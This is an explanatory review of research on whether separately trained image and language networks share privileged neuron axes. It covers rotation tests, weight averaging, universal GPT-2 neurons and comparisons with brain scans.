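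Agreement between networks and brains helps narrow down the possible causes of shared axes. Some of the shared axes in the visual cortex correspond to faces, places and food, which matter for human survival. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, an abstract from the same conference, points out that networks also develop units selective for particular categories, although the categories have no such importance for them. Such axes can evidently form without a human's needs or evolutionary history, even if survival seems a natural explanation for those in the brain.

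Khosla and colleagues also report that, compared with other axes, the native axes need fewer neurons active at once and less wiring to the next stage, and that what the system learns generalises better under biologically realistic constraints. The abstract gives no effect sizes. The toy layer from the beginning shows how the first two advantages could arise. In the native basis, a plain circle activates only the circle detector, so a later neuron that has to detect circles needs one connection. After a 45-degree rotation, the circle produces a response on both axes, and the later neuron needs two connections. In a layer of 1,000 units, a random rotation could raise both the number of active units and the number of connections from one to nearly 1,000.

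Which axes are more efficient depends on what the next stage computes. If it computes the sum of circles and stripes, the rotated axes are more efficient. The condition about biological constraints matters because a later stage with unlimited connections and both positive and negative weights can undo the rotation exactly. The choice of axes therefore affects generalisation only if something limits that stage, such as a cap on the number of connections.

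## Why did other experiments find no common basis?

In 2023, Khosla and Williams reported shared axes in image networks, while Brown and colleagues concluded that such networks don't converge to a unique basis, even when they are very wide. Both teams trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, so the disagreement can't come from the architecture or the images alone. Brown and colleagues were responding to a popular line of evidence, based on averaging the weights of two networks, that seemed to show that wide networks have the same units.

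### Averaging the weights of two networks

Suppose two trained networks of the same design have weights θ_A and θ_B. We can build a series of networks between them with weights λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The loss barrier is the most by which the loss L (the error that training minimises) rises above a straight line between the two endpoints:

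barrier = max over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected.

Separately trained networks of ordinary width have a high barrier. One reason is that their units are in arbitrary order, so averaging the weights can combine a circle detector with a stripe detector, which produces neither. Researchers therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reported that, with reordering, the barrier fell as the networks became wider and reached zero for a very wide ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but a clear barrier remained at the standard width. Brown and colleagues note that the barrier also shrinks with width for networks trained on ImageNet, but stays large.

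The barrier could be lower for wide networks because their units match better, or because wide networks tolerate averaging better, whether or not their units are alike. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) draws the first conclusion from its own ResNet20 experiments, taking the lower barrier as a sign that the matching "aligns two models better". The vocabulary also encourages this reading, since *BUMP* (2026) calls a reordered pair of networks "aligned" and an unordered pair "naïve".

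### Wider networks do not match better

To separate these explanations, Brown and colleagues measured how closely two networks match by pairing their units one to one to maximise the total covariance between partners, then averaging the result over all layers. A value of 1 means that the networks are identical except for the order of their units. They expect this value in the limit of infinite width, where differences between the random starting weights no longer matter.

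They then widened ResNet20 in steps, up to 32 times its normal width. The barrier between reordered networks fell, as in earlier work, but the match between units stayed nearly constant and far below 1. So a better match did not cause the barrier to fall.

Two further tests support the other explanation. Brown and colleagues averaged networks without reordering the units, and this barrier also fell with width. Jordan and colleagues had missed the effect because they did not recompute the statistics that the network uses to normalise each unit's responses. Brown and colleagues also averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The trained network lost less accuracy when the networks were wider. A random network has learned no units that the trained one could share, so the loss probably shrinks because wide networks are robust to noise, and the other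 network's weights act as noise.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) later strengthened this argument by comparing the two ways of averaging in very wide networks. The table gives the accuracy barrier, which is how many percentage points of accuracy the half-and-half average lost relative to the originals.

| Network | Images | Width | Units not reordered | Units reordered |
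|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

In three of the four cases, the averaged networks did better without reordering. This is weak evidence that reordering does harm, because each figure comes from only three pairs of networks and some vary by several points. But reordering clearly wasn't necessary, and the averaged networks were accurate even after the units were shuffled at random.

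Ito and colleagues trace this to the small number of units that are strongly active in a very wide network. The active units of two separately trained networks mostly occupy different positions, and the overlap shrinks with width. Take a network with one hidden layer of four units, and suppose that network A uses only units 1 and 2 while network B uses only units 3 and 4. All weights to and from the unused units are zero. Averaging halves the weights into each unit and the weights out of it, so the output is

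¼ (output of A + output of B)

The averaged network contains both originals side by side and adds their outputs. The factor of ¼ doesn't change which class gets the highest output, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. It does change the loss, and Ito and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the outputs. The averaging works here because the two networks' units don't interact, which is nearly the opposite of what a low barrier was supposed to show.

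This account depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. When Ito and colleagues weakened the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, more units were active and the barriers in VGG-11 and ResNet-20 became large. Averaging without reordering also typically needs wider networks than averaging with reordering, so reordering helps at intermediate widths. This suggests that some units match, but it is weak evidence for shared axes because even randomly rotated axes have a best ordering that produces some correlation.

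The same caution applies to claims about more than two networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) examines the strong conjecture that, after suitable reordering, a whole set of trained networks lies in one convex region of low loss. It supports this by showing that barriers among reordered triplets fall as the networks get wider. The conjecture may well be true of the loss, but the falling barriers are weak evidence about units if wide enough networks have low barriers even without reordering.

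### Untrained networks match better than trained ones

Brown and colleagues also asked whether training improves the match. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. The researchers took this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units.

Kapoor and colleagues found that training made most layers of their larger networks more similar, but they measured each layer with the Procrustes score, which ignores rotation. Two networks' geometry can become more similar while their units match less well, so this result doesn't by itself contradict Brown and colleagues. In the earliest layers, training changed the similarity little and sometimes lowered it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to untrained early layers already being very similar, because each computes a nearly linear function of the picture. Brown and colleagues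 report only an average over layers, so it isn't clear where in ResNet20 the match between units fell.

Even if untrained networks match better, they don't necessarily share axes. Highly correlated units could explain the result, though nobody has tested this directly on these networks. Photographs vary mostly along a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness and the contrast between large areas. Random filters do little to separate these patterns, so many units in an untrained layer may respond similarly.

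In an extreme case, every unit's tuning curve is a random mixture of the same two patterns, so each curve corresponds to a direction in a plane. With 100 units in each network, the directions are so close together that the best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of about 0.97. Rotating one network's axes replaces its 100 random mixtures with 100 others, and the score stays at about 0.97, so the high score doesn't depend on the native axes.

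If both networks then learn many distinct features during training, their tuning curves spread out over many more dimensions. With 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, random axes would score about 0.25. A trained pair could therefore score 0.4, far below the untrained pair, and still have axes that correspond much better than chance.

If an untrained layer's starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, rotating the axes of its weighted sums gives a layer that was equally likely to be drawn. The expected match with a second untrained network is therefore the same before and after the rotation, so the native-random gap is zero on average, no matter how high the match is. Kornblith and colleagues used a similar rotational symmetry to defend measures that ignore rotation.

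This argument fails after a ReLU, because units' outputs are then never negative, while the values along a typical rotated axis are both positive and negative. Even an untrained network could therefore show a gap.

Kapoor and colleagues found a related artefact in vision transformers, whose class tokens seemed highly aligned before training. They attribute this alignment to the uniform way the networks encode position and set their starting weights, not to real convergence.

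### Rotating layers and retraining the rest

A low match between networks might mean that any basis works equally well. Brown and colleagues tested this with a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network, trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated the first layer's weighted sums before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn, keeping the earlier layers frozen.

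Accuracy did not recover, and the error grew as they froze more layers. The error was similar when they instead gave the same number of early layers random weights and trained only the layers above. Rotating a trained layer was therefore about as harmful as not training it.

This result suggests that a layer needs more than the right geometry. Linear CKA would give the original and rotated weighted sums a score of 1, the maximum. But the later layers could make little use of what the rotated layers had learned, because the ReLU had acted on the wrong axes.

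In another version of the test, Brown and colleagues rotated and froze only one layer at a time. The error still rose significantly, especially for deeper layers. It rose relatively little for the first few layers, which fits earlier findings that vision networks can work well with random early layers.

The experiment shows that a typical random basis is bad for a trained network. Other good bases could still exist, since a few random rotations would almost certainly miss them. Brown and colleagues combine this result with the low match between networks and conclude that a network's basis matters, but that many different bases can support the same accuracy.

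*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* reports a later experiment that comes closer to testing whether one network's axes work well for another. The experiment trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 while also raising or lowering their soft matching score with a reference network at a chosen layer. The networks used AlexNet and the same Myrtle design. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate than those trained not to match it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

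This looks like evidence that the reference network's axes are useful in their own right, but the soft matching score also depends on geometry, so a network can lower it by losing useful geometry as well as by rotating its axes. A better control would reward a network for matching a randomly rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry and differs only in its axes.

### Freezing the early layers

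Brown and colleagues also found that the later units of two networks match better when the networks share early layers. They trained network A, copied its first few blocks of layers into network B and froze them, then trained the rest of B from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the match significantly, both in ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found no advantage for the native axes in transformers that shared no layers.

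The agreement included the order of the units. Brown and colleagues tested this by "identity stitching", which feeds the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers without reordering or any other adjustment. Stitched networks made fewer errors when the two original networks had the same frozen blocks.

Brown and colleagues had suspected that the residual stream was the cause, because early layers might set axes in it that later blocks follow. They tested this by removing the activation function that ResNet-20 applies after each addition, which made the stream fully linear. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that a linear stream was not the cause. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 at four and eight times its normal width. Stitching improved somewhat, but the match between units was about the same at both widths.

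Residual connections may still explain much of the effect, because both versions of ResNet-20 had them. If A and B have the same frozen blocks, these connections add the same vector to the later responses of both networks. Suppose half of the variance of each later unit comes from this common vector, and the other half comes from unrelated things the two networks learned. Unit 17 in A and unit 17 in B will then have a correlation of 0.5, even though the later blocks have nothing in common. Comparing only what each later block adds to the residual stream could show how much of the match arises this way.

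Freezing is nevertheless an easy way to give a set of networks a common basis, and Brown and colleagues recommend it for interpretability research and for training networks in interchangeable parts. It provides less evidence about whether networks converge on their own, because B's early layers are copies of A's.

### Do these results contradict the rotation tests?

The two groups of researchers compare the match between trained networks with different things. Khosla and Williams rotate one of the trained networks, which shows whether its native axes match better than other axes for the same geometry. Brown and colleagues use two untrained networks as a baseline, which shows whether training raised the match. They also compare the match with 1, the value for identical units. Some invented scores show how the answers can differ:

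| Pair of networks | Match in the native basis | Match after a full rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.25 |

With these scores, Brown and colleagues would correctly find that training lowered the match from 0.60 to 0.40, far from 1. Khosla and Williams would also be correct in finding that the trained networks' axes match better (0.40) than random ones (0.25).

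The claims also differ. Brown and colleagues reject the strong form of the convergent basis hypothesis, while Khosla and Williams defend only the weak form. Kapoor and colleagues' rotation results support both positions, because the native axes almost always had an advantage but the units in some layers matched poorly.

The width result is harder to interpret, because the match could stay constant while the advantage of native axes over random ones changed. The last layers of a standard ResNet20 have 64 channels, and a version 32 times as wide has 2,048. If the units were uncorrelated, the formula for best matches would put the chance level at roughly 0.36 for the narrow layer and 0.09 for the wide one. A constant match would then mean that the advantage of the native axes had grown. But if the wide layer's responses vary along no more directions than the narrow layer's, the extra axes mainly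 provide more candidates for a chance match. The chance level could then stay the same or rise, and the advantage could shrink. Brown and colleagues did not rotate the networks in this comparison, so their data can't distinguish these cases.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, when a linear map exactly relates two networks at two adjacent layers, the share of units with a counterpart is at least

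(number of units the task requires) / (number of units in the layer)

For a task that requires 64 units, this guarantees a complete match in a layer of 64 units but only about a 3% match in a layer of 2,048. The guarantee weakens with width because a wider layer can contain more units that the task doesn't constrain.

Networks may still agree more than the guarantee requires. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns a linear function. Two units are enough, one for each sign of the output. With four or more, infinitely many other sets of units also fit the function perfectly, and gradient descent would stay at any of them. But when training starts from small random weights, every unit turns towards one of the same two directions, and the starting weights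 determine only how large each unit's contribution becomes. In this case, training doesn't produce the different axes that extra width allows. Experiments would have to determine whether the same is true of deep image networks.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most useful next step would be to run the rotation test on trained and untrained networks at several widths. ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 would be a good choice because both groups have already used it. For each layer, researchers would measure the match in the native basis and after random rotations, using separate images to choose partners and to score them. They would do this before and after the ReLU, because the ReLU itself might create a gap between the native and rotated matches in untrained networks.

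If the gap is near zero before training and clearly positive afterwards at every width, both sets of findings hold, and the high match between untrained networks comes from correlated units. If untrained networks have just as large a gap, the advantage of the native axes comes from the network's design rather than from learning. If the gap in trained networks disappears as they get wider, Khosla and Williams's result holds only for fairly narrow networks.

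Later studies have run parts of this experiment. Kapoor and colleagues measured untrained image networks but do not report rotating them or comparing different widths. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts matching units in pairs of language models of several sizes. It finds that the count grows with model size, and that untrained networks and shuffled inputs do not reproduce this growth, but neither control rotates the axes. De Varda and colleagues came closest to the full experiment. They ran the rotation test on language models of five sizes and found almost no gap before training and a larger one afterwards at every size. Those models differ in depth as well as width, and the test used the residual stream, so the result may not apply to the convolutional networks over which the disagreement began.

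## Do language models share axes?

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in transformers they trained on images. Whether language models share axes depends partly on which kind of unit we compare, because a transformer has two kinds and its activation functions act on only one of them.

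### Why the residual stream's axes could be arbitrary

The residual stream, a transformer's running vector for each token, has 768 axes in the smallest version of GPT-2. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own. Both steps read the stream through weight matrices and add their output back through another. If h is the stream before a feed-forward step, the stream afterwards is

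h + φ(hA)B

where A and B are weight matrices and φ is the activation function. The feed-forward units are the entries of φ(hA). In GPT-2, each layer has four of them for every axis of the stream.

Suppose we rotate the stream to hQ and replace A with QᵀA and B with BQ. The result is

hQ + φ(hQQᵀA)BQ = (h + φ(hA)B)Q

The feed-forward units give exactly the same outputs as before, and the new stream is a rotated copy of the old one. If we adjust every other matrix that touches the stream in the same way, the model's predictions stay the same. We can't rotate the feed-forward units in this way, because the activation function φ acts on each unit separately.

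The normalisation steps, which control the stream's scale, are a partial exception. The standard version subtracts the average over all the axes, so it treats one direction differently from the rest. A simpler version only divides by the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter model with the simpler version. The model performed as well as one with the standard version, and randomly rotating its stream hardly changed its loss.

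Many researchers therefore treat the residual stream's axes as arbitrary. Yamins and Nayebi show that units in the feed-forward part of a transformer must correspond, under conditions like those of their other theorems, but that the stream's axes need not. They suggest that this explains the null result in vision transformers, since the class token is part of the stream.

Because of the symmetry, a rotated model would work equally well, but training may not be equally likely to produce it. In experiments by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 axes sometimes took extreme values. In a random basis, a strong feature would be spread thinly over all the axes. They measured the difference with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3 in the native basis and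 almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also treats the directions as equivalent in principle, with training breaking the symmetry in practice.

The stream's axes are therefore privileged within a model, but they could still differ between models if the extreme axes carried different information in each one.

### Feed-forward units that recur

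The first language-model studies with a rotated baseline examined the feed-forward units, where there is more theoretical reason to expect shared axes. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the four other copies, was above 0.5. They also tested Pythia-160M.

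| Model | Feed-forward units | Universal units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-2 medium has a smaller share than GPT-2 small, although it is the larger model. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has as many units as GPT-2 small but about the same share as GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues regard GPT-2 small as the outlier and leave open how size affects the share.

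The universal units are usually easy to interpret. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal unit that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal units respond to a comma just before the current token, to plurals, or to places in Canada or Japan. Most universal units are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, while the responses of non-universal units look more like a Gaussian distribution.

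These percentages understate how many units match better than chance, because an excess of 0.5 is a demanding threshold. If a unit's best match among random axes is 0.3, it needs a counterpart with a correlation above 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and a later study shows how much the choice matters. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training:

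| Share of training completed | Units with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

This study compares the reference model with one other copy at a time, so its shares aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% above. Over 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to over 90% in the last two layers.

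The study also set units to zero to see whether the model needed them. Removing the universal units changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others made little difference. Taken literally, the second result means a model can lose about 94% of its feed-forward units with little harm, which is hard to believe. The non-universal units are labeled a "control" in the method section, so the study may have removed only a sample of them.

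Newer evidence also suggests that feed-forward axes are privileged within a model. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer, trained to imitate the layer's output. Its features can lie along any directions, yet Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many features in 13 public transcoders closely follow a single unit of the original layer. In late layers, such features account for more than half of all feature activations.

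### Early comparisons of the residual stream

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared several families of language model, including GPT-2 and BERT. The families showed considerable similarity under linear CKA but hardly any under semi-matching. Semi-matching did show similar units in different layers of the same model, as we'd expect from a residual stream, since each layer only adds to what is already on each axis. Wu and colleagues concluded that different designs have similar representations but different individual neurons. They had no rotated baseline, so their results don't show whether the low match between families was still better than chance.

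More recent evidence comes from averaging the weights of two models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models with 512 axes in the residual stream. Plain averaging gave a loss barrier of 4.35. Optimising the order of the feed-forward units, attention heads and residual axes reduced the barrier to 1.58. When the optimisation could rotate the residual axes instead of only reordering them, the barrier fell to 0.41.

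This result counts against the strong form of the convergent basis hypothesis for the residual stream, because reordering would have been enough if the two models had the same axes. However, the result comes from only one pair of models, and a rotation has far more adjustable numbers than a reordering.

Theus and colleagues computed the starting rotation for this optimisation from the weights. They also describe it as largely arbitrary, because its angles are spread evenly around the circle. This observation is much less informative, because a random reordering of 512 axes, treated as an orthogonal matrix, has angles spread almost as evenly. The angles would therefore look much the same if the two models had identical axes in a different order.

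### The rotation test on 12 language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the first broad rotation test on the residual streams of language models. They used 12 models, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. They ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence. Mamba is not a transformer, but it gave similar results.

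The comparison between models used Pythia-160M as the reference, pairing it with each of the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The match was measured in both directions at four depths, using semi-matching and ignoring signs.

The average match was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The native-random gap of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) was positive in all 12 pairs, and the p-value of 0.0005 is the lowest the test can give for 12 pairs. If the result holds up, the arbitrary basis hypothesis is false even for the residual stream, where it had the best theoretical support. But rotation removed only about 8% of the match, compared with as much as two thirds in some convolutional layers. An effect this small could easily have gone unnoticed in the vision transformers.

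The two copies of Pythia-160M matched better than any other pair, scoring 0.30 in the native basis, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing a design and size evidently made the models' geometry more alike without increasing the advantage of the native basis over a rotated one.

All 12 pairs include Pythia-160M, so they are not independent, and anything unusual about its axes would affect every result. In a long sentence, averaging over tokens also shrinks the signal from a unit that responds only to commas much more than the signal from a unit that follows the topic. Gurnee and colleagues compared units token by token, and many of the universal units they found were similar to comma detectors. A token-by-token rotation test of the stream could therefore give a larger or smaller gap.

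The matching rule probably makes the gap too small, because it lets patterns common to many units favour random axes.

Extreme axes could have the opposite effect. If the standard deviation of one of 768 axes is 20 times that of the others, then after a random rotation that axis accounts for about a third of the variance of a typical new axis. This makes the new axes worse matches for the other model's ordinary units, so the score falls even if the two models share no axes. The gap would also grow during training, because extreme axes grow too. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) reports that they developed in a small model trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, but not in an otherwise identical model trained with another optimiser, gradient descent with momentum.

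De Varda and colleagues exclude the tokens with the most extreme activations and scale every unit to the same variance. The scaling removes the problem if they did it before the rotation, as the order of their description suggests, but not if they did it afterwards. Repeating the test without the most extreme axes would be a simple check.

### Brain scans and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues also compared the same 12 models with brain recordings from nine people, who had read the 627 sentences in a scanner, 384 in one experiment and 243 in another. They paired each voxel in the brain's language network with its best-matching axis in the model, then rotated the model's axes. After rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

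These correlations are tiny partly because the scans are noisy. The main analysis used only the most reliable fifth of the voxels, and even there, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language voxels, the scores were lower, but every model still scored higher in its native basis.

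For the last set of targets, they replaced the brain with five kinds of linguistic label or rating:

- whether a made-up word has the right ending (the "Wug" test)
- whether a sentence is grammatical (BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, from which they used 12 tasks)
- whether a category fits its example, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "gems"
- how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses, such as sight or smell
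- how pleasant, arousing and controllable people find what a word refers to

The table gives the native-random gap for every target, averaged over layers and at four depths. The last column shows how many models had a positive average gap.

| Target | Average gap | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | 100% | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 12 of 12 |
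| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.084 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 10 of 12 |
| Senses | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.042 | 11 of 12 |
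| Emotion | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 9 of 12 |

(For other language models, the last column counts pairs.) All 32 gaps at single depths are positive, and 28 are statistically significant. Between models, the gap hardly changes with depth, so it doesn't come from a few layers near the input or output. The gap varies more for the linguistic targets. For word endings, for example, it is more than four times as large in the last layer as it is a quarter of the way through the network.

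The brain results are more fragile. The gap in the second experiment became marginal under signed matching because of the late layers of GPT-2 XL, but every other conclusion held.

The linguistic results show that a single native unit tends to follow grammar or emotion better than a random axis does, though the unit may also respond to other things. They do not show whether the axes recur across models.

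### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the optimal rotation of each model's axes. This rotation scored higher than the native basis for every target and all 12 models, by a large margin for other language models and linguistic features and a smaller one for the brain. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because they match better than random axes but worse than the best possible ones.

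We can put a rough number on this for the brain scans, using the results for all language voxels:

| | Random axes | Native axes | Optimal axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second experiment | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes are about a third of the way from random to optimal. The true fraction is probably smaller, because each search used only a few hundred sentences and is unlikely to have found the best rotation.

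The optimal scores for linguistic features are much higher, ranging from 0.59 for categories to 0.78 for grammar. High scores are easy to reach here because the target is a single label, so the optimal rotation only has to point one axis in the most useful direction, which is essentially what a linear classifier does. The high score for grammar then shows that the model represents grammar along some direction, which researchers already knew.

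De Varda and colleagues were concerned that the separate rotations might be incompatible, so they fitted one rotation to all the features together. It scored within 0.015 of the separate ones. This isn't surprising, because the features are only 23 labels and ratings, and even the narrowest of the 12 models has 768 axes, enough to give each feature its own axis. The comparison between models is a stricter test, because one rotation has to fit hundreds of target units at once. The native axes fell far short there too, which is better evidence that much of what language models share doesn't lie along their axes.

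### Reading features from a few units

De Varda and colleagues next asked what the native basis might be useful for. They fitted a linear readout, which predicts a feature such as grammaticality from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, and measured whether most of the weight was on a few units.

They again measured kurtosis, this time subtracting 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. In a layer of 768 units, a readout that used only one unit would score about 760, and one that used ten units equally would score about 70. A random rotation mixes the weights together, which makes them look roughly Gaussian and brings the score close to 0.

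In all 12 models, the readout weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotations, both for the yes-or-no labels and for the ratings. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this could reduce interference by letting a model use or update one kind of information without disturbing another, but they did not test this. They also fitted the readouts themselves, so the result shows that a sparse readout is available, not that the model's own later layers use one. The experiment shows that the axes are privileged, but it doesn't test whether they are convergent, because it compares each model only with rotated copies of itself.

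### When the gap appears during training

De Varda and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find out whether the gap is built into the design or learned. At each size they compared two models trained with different random seeds and data orders. They ran the rotation test at 29 points in training, from the first step to the last.

Before training, the average gap was 0.003 (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.007), which was not significantly different from zero. After training, it was 0.014 (0.010 to 0.018), and it had grown at every size. Most of the gap is therefore probably learned. With only five pairs, though, the design could still account for up to about half of it.

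These runs also make it less likely that the gap between models comes from a peculiarity of Pythia-160M, since the gap appears at four other sizes. It could still come from a peculiarity of the Pythia family.

The gap grew most after step 30,000, about a fifth of the way through training, and was still growing at the end. Universal feed-forward units seem to appear earlier. In GPT-2 small, a quarter of the way through training, their share had already reached 83% of its level at three quarters. The models and measures differ, so this only weakly suggests that the feed-forward units converge first.

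In the four larger model sizes, the native, random and optimal scores all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. In the two largest, RSA rose throughout training. So the units of two models can match less well than they did earlier in training, even as the models' geometry becomes more alike and their native axes gain a larger advantage over random ones. A pattern like this would reconcile Brown and colleagues' findings in image networks with those of Khosla and Williams.

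The gap was still growing, so it might be larger in models trained for longer. The main comparison can't show this because every pair includes a Pythia-160M. We also don't know whether the gap is larger or smaller in today's biggest models, which have many times more than 3 billion parameters.

### Is language different from vision?

De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of image networks and of the brain's sensory areas are much closer to optimal than those of language models. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes, since a single vector has to carry word endings, grammar, meaning and the topic of the conversation.

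The image and language networks compared here differ in architecture as well as in the type of data. The image networks were convolutional, with a ReLU applied directly to the units, while the language results come from a residual stream with no such function. The vision transformers of Kapoor and colleagues, which also have a residual stream, showed no detectable gap, so the weaker effect may be due more to the stream than to language. Running the full rotation test on the feed-forward units of the same 12 language models, with the optimal rotation as a ceiling, would help separate the two explanations.

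## What would make separately trained networks share axes?

Separately trained networks can converge on the same axes only if something in their design or training treats some axes differently from others. A linear network trained by plain gradient descent has nothing that does this. Activation functions and some optimisers do, and either can make a network's own axes special. But two networks can each have special axes without having the same ones, so an explanation of convergence must also show why their axes match.

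### What training settles in a linear network

In a network without activation functions, the next layer can undo any invertible matrix V applied to the hidden layer, including one that stretches it as well as rotating it. If the network computes WEx, where E produces the hidden layer and W maps it to the output, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Good performance on the task therefore gives no reason to expect one of these hidden layers over another.

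Training may still determine what the task leaves open. Shi and colleagues worked out how far it does so in a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. With one input x and one hidden unit, the output is w·e·x, where e is the weight into the hidden unit and w is the weight out of it. The output is perfect whenever w·e = 1. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps e² − w² at its starting value, so the starting weights determine which perfect solution the network reaches. Starting at e = 2 and w = 0 leads to e ≈ 2.06, while starting at e = 0.1 and w = 0 leads to e ≈ 1.00. With a little weight decay, which penalises e² + w², almost any start leads to an e close to 1 or −1.

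With many hidden units, the stretch can differ between directions, which changes the relative distances between inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that two such runs, started from different random weights, almost surely keep different geometries however much data they train on. In their simulations without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs had matching distances at any training-set size. With weight decay, or with very small starting weights, the distances matched reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards.

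Weight decay doesn't determine the axes, though. It leaves the sign open in the one-unit case, and every rotation and reflection open with many units, because none of these changes affects the sum of the squared weights. If the random starting weights also favour no direction, two trained networks can agree on every distance and still have axes that are randomly rotated relative to each other, so the arbitrary basis hypothesis is true for such networks.

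These results carry over only partly to networks with activation functions. Shi and colleagues trained image networks that ended in a linear stage. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on the distances at that stage. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on which inputs were nearest neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted this agreement would be unreliable.

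### What a ReLU allows

An activation function removes most of the freedom that a linear network has. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 3 and −1 for some input. The table shows the result of applying a ReLU before or after each of four changes to the layer.

| Change | ReLU first, then the change | The change first, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Double unit 1 and halve unit 2 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
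| Flip both signs | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Rotate the axes by 45 degrees | (2.12, −2.12) | (1.41, 0) |

The swap and the positive rescaling give the same result whether they are applied before or after the ReLU, so the next layer's weights can undo them. In the circle-and-stripes example, a rotation before the ReLU brought two pictures closer together. Such a rotation can also merge two inputs. A second input with weighted sums of 1 and 1 becomes (1.41, 0) after the rotation, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. This is the same response the first input gives, so no later layer can separate the two, although the original layer gave (3, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second.

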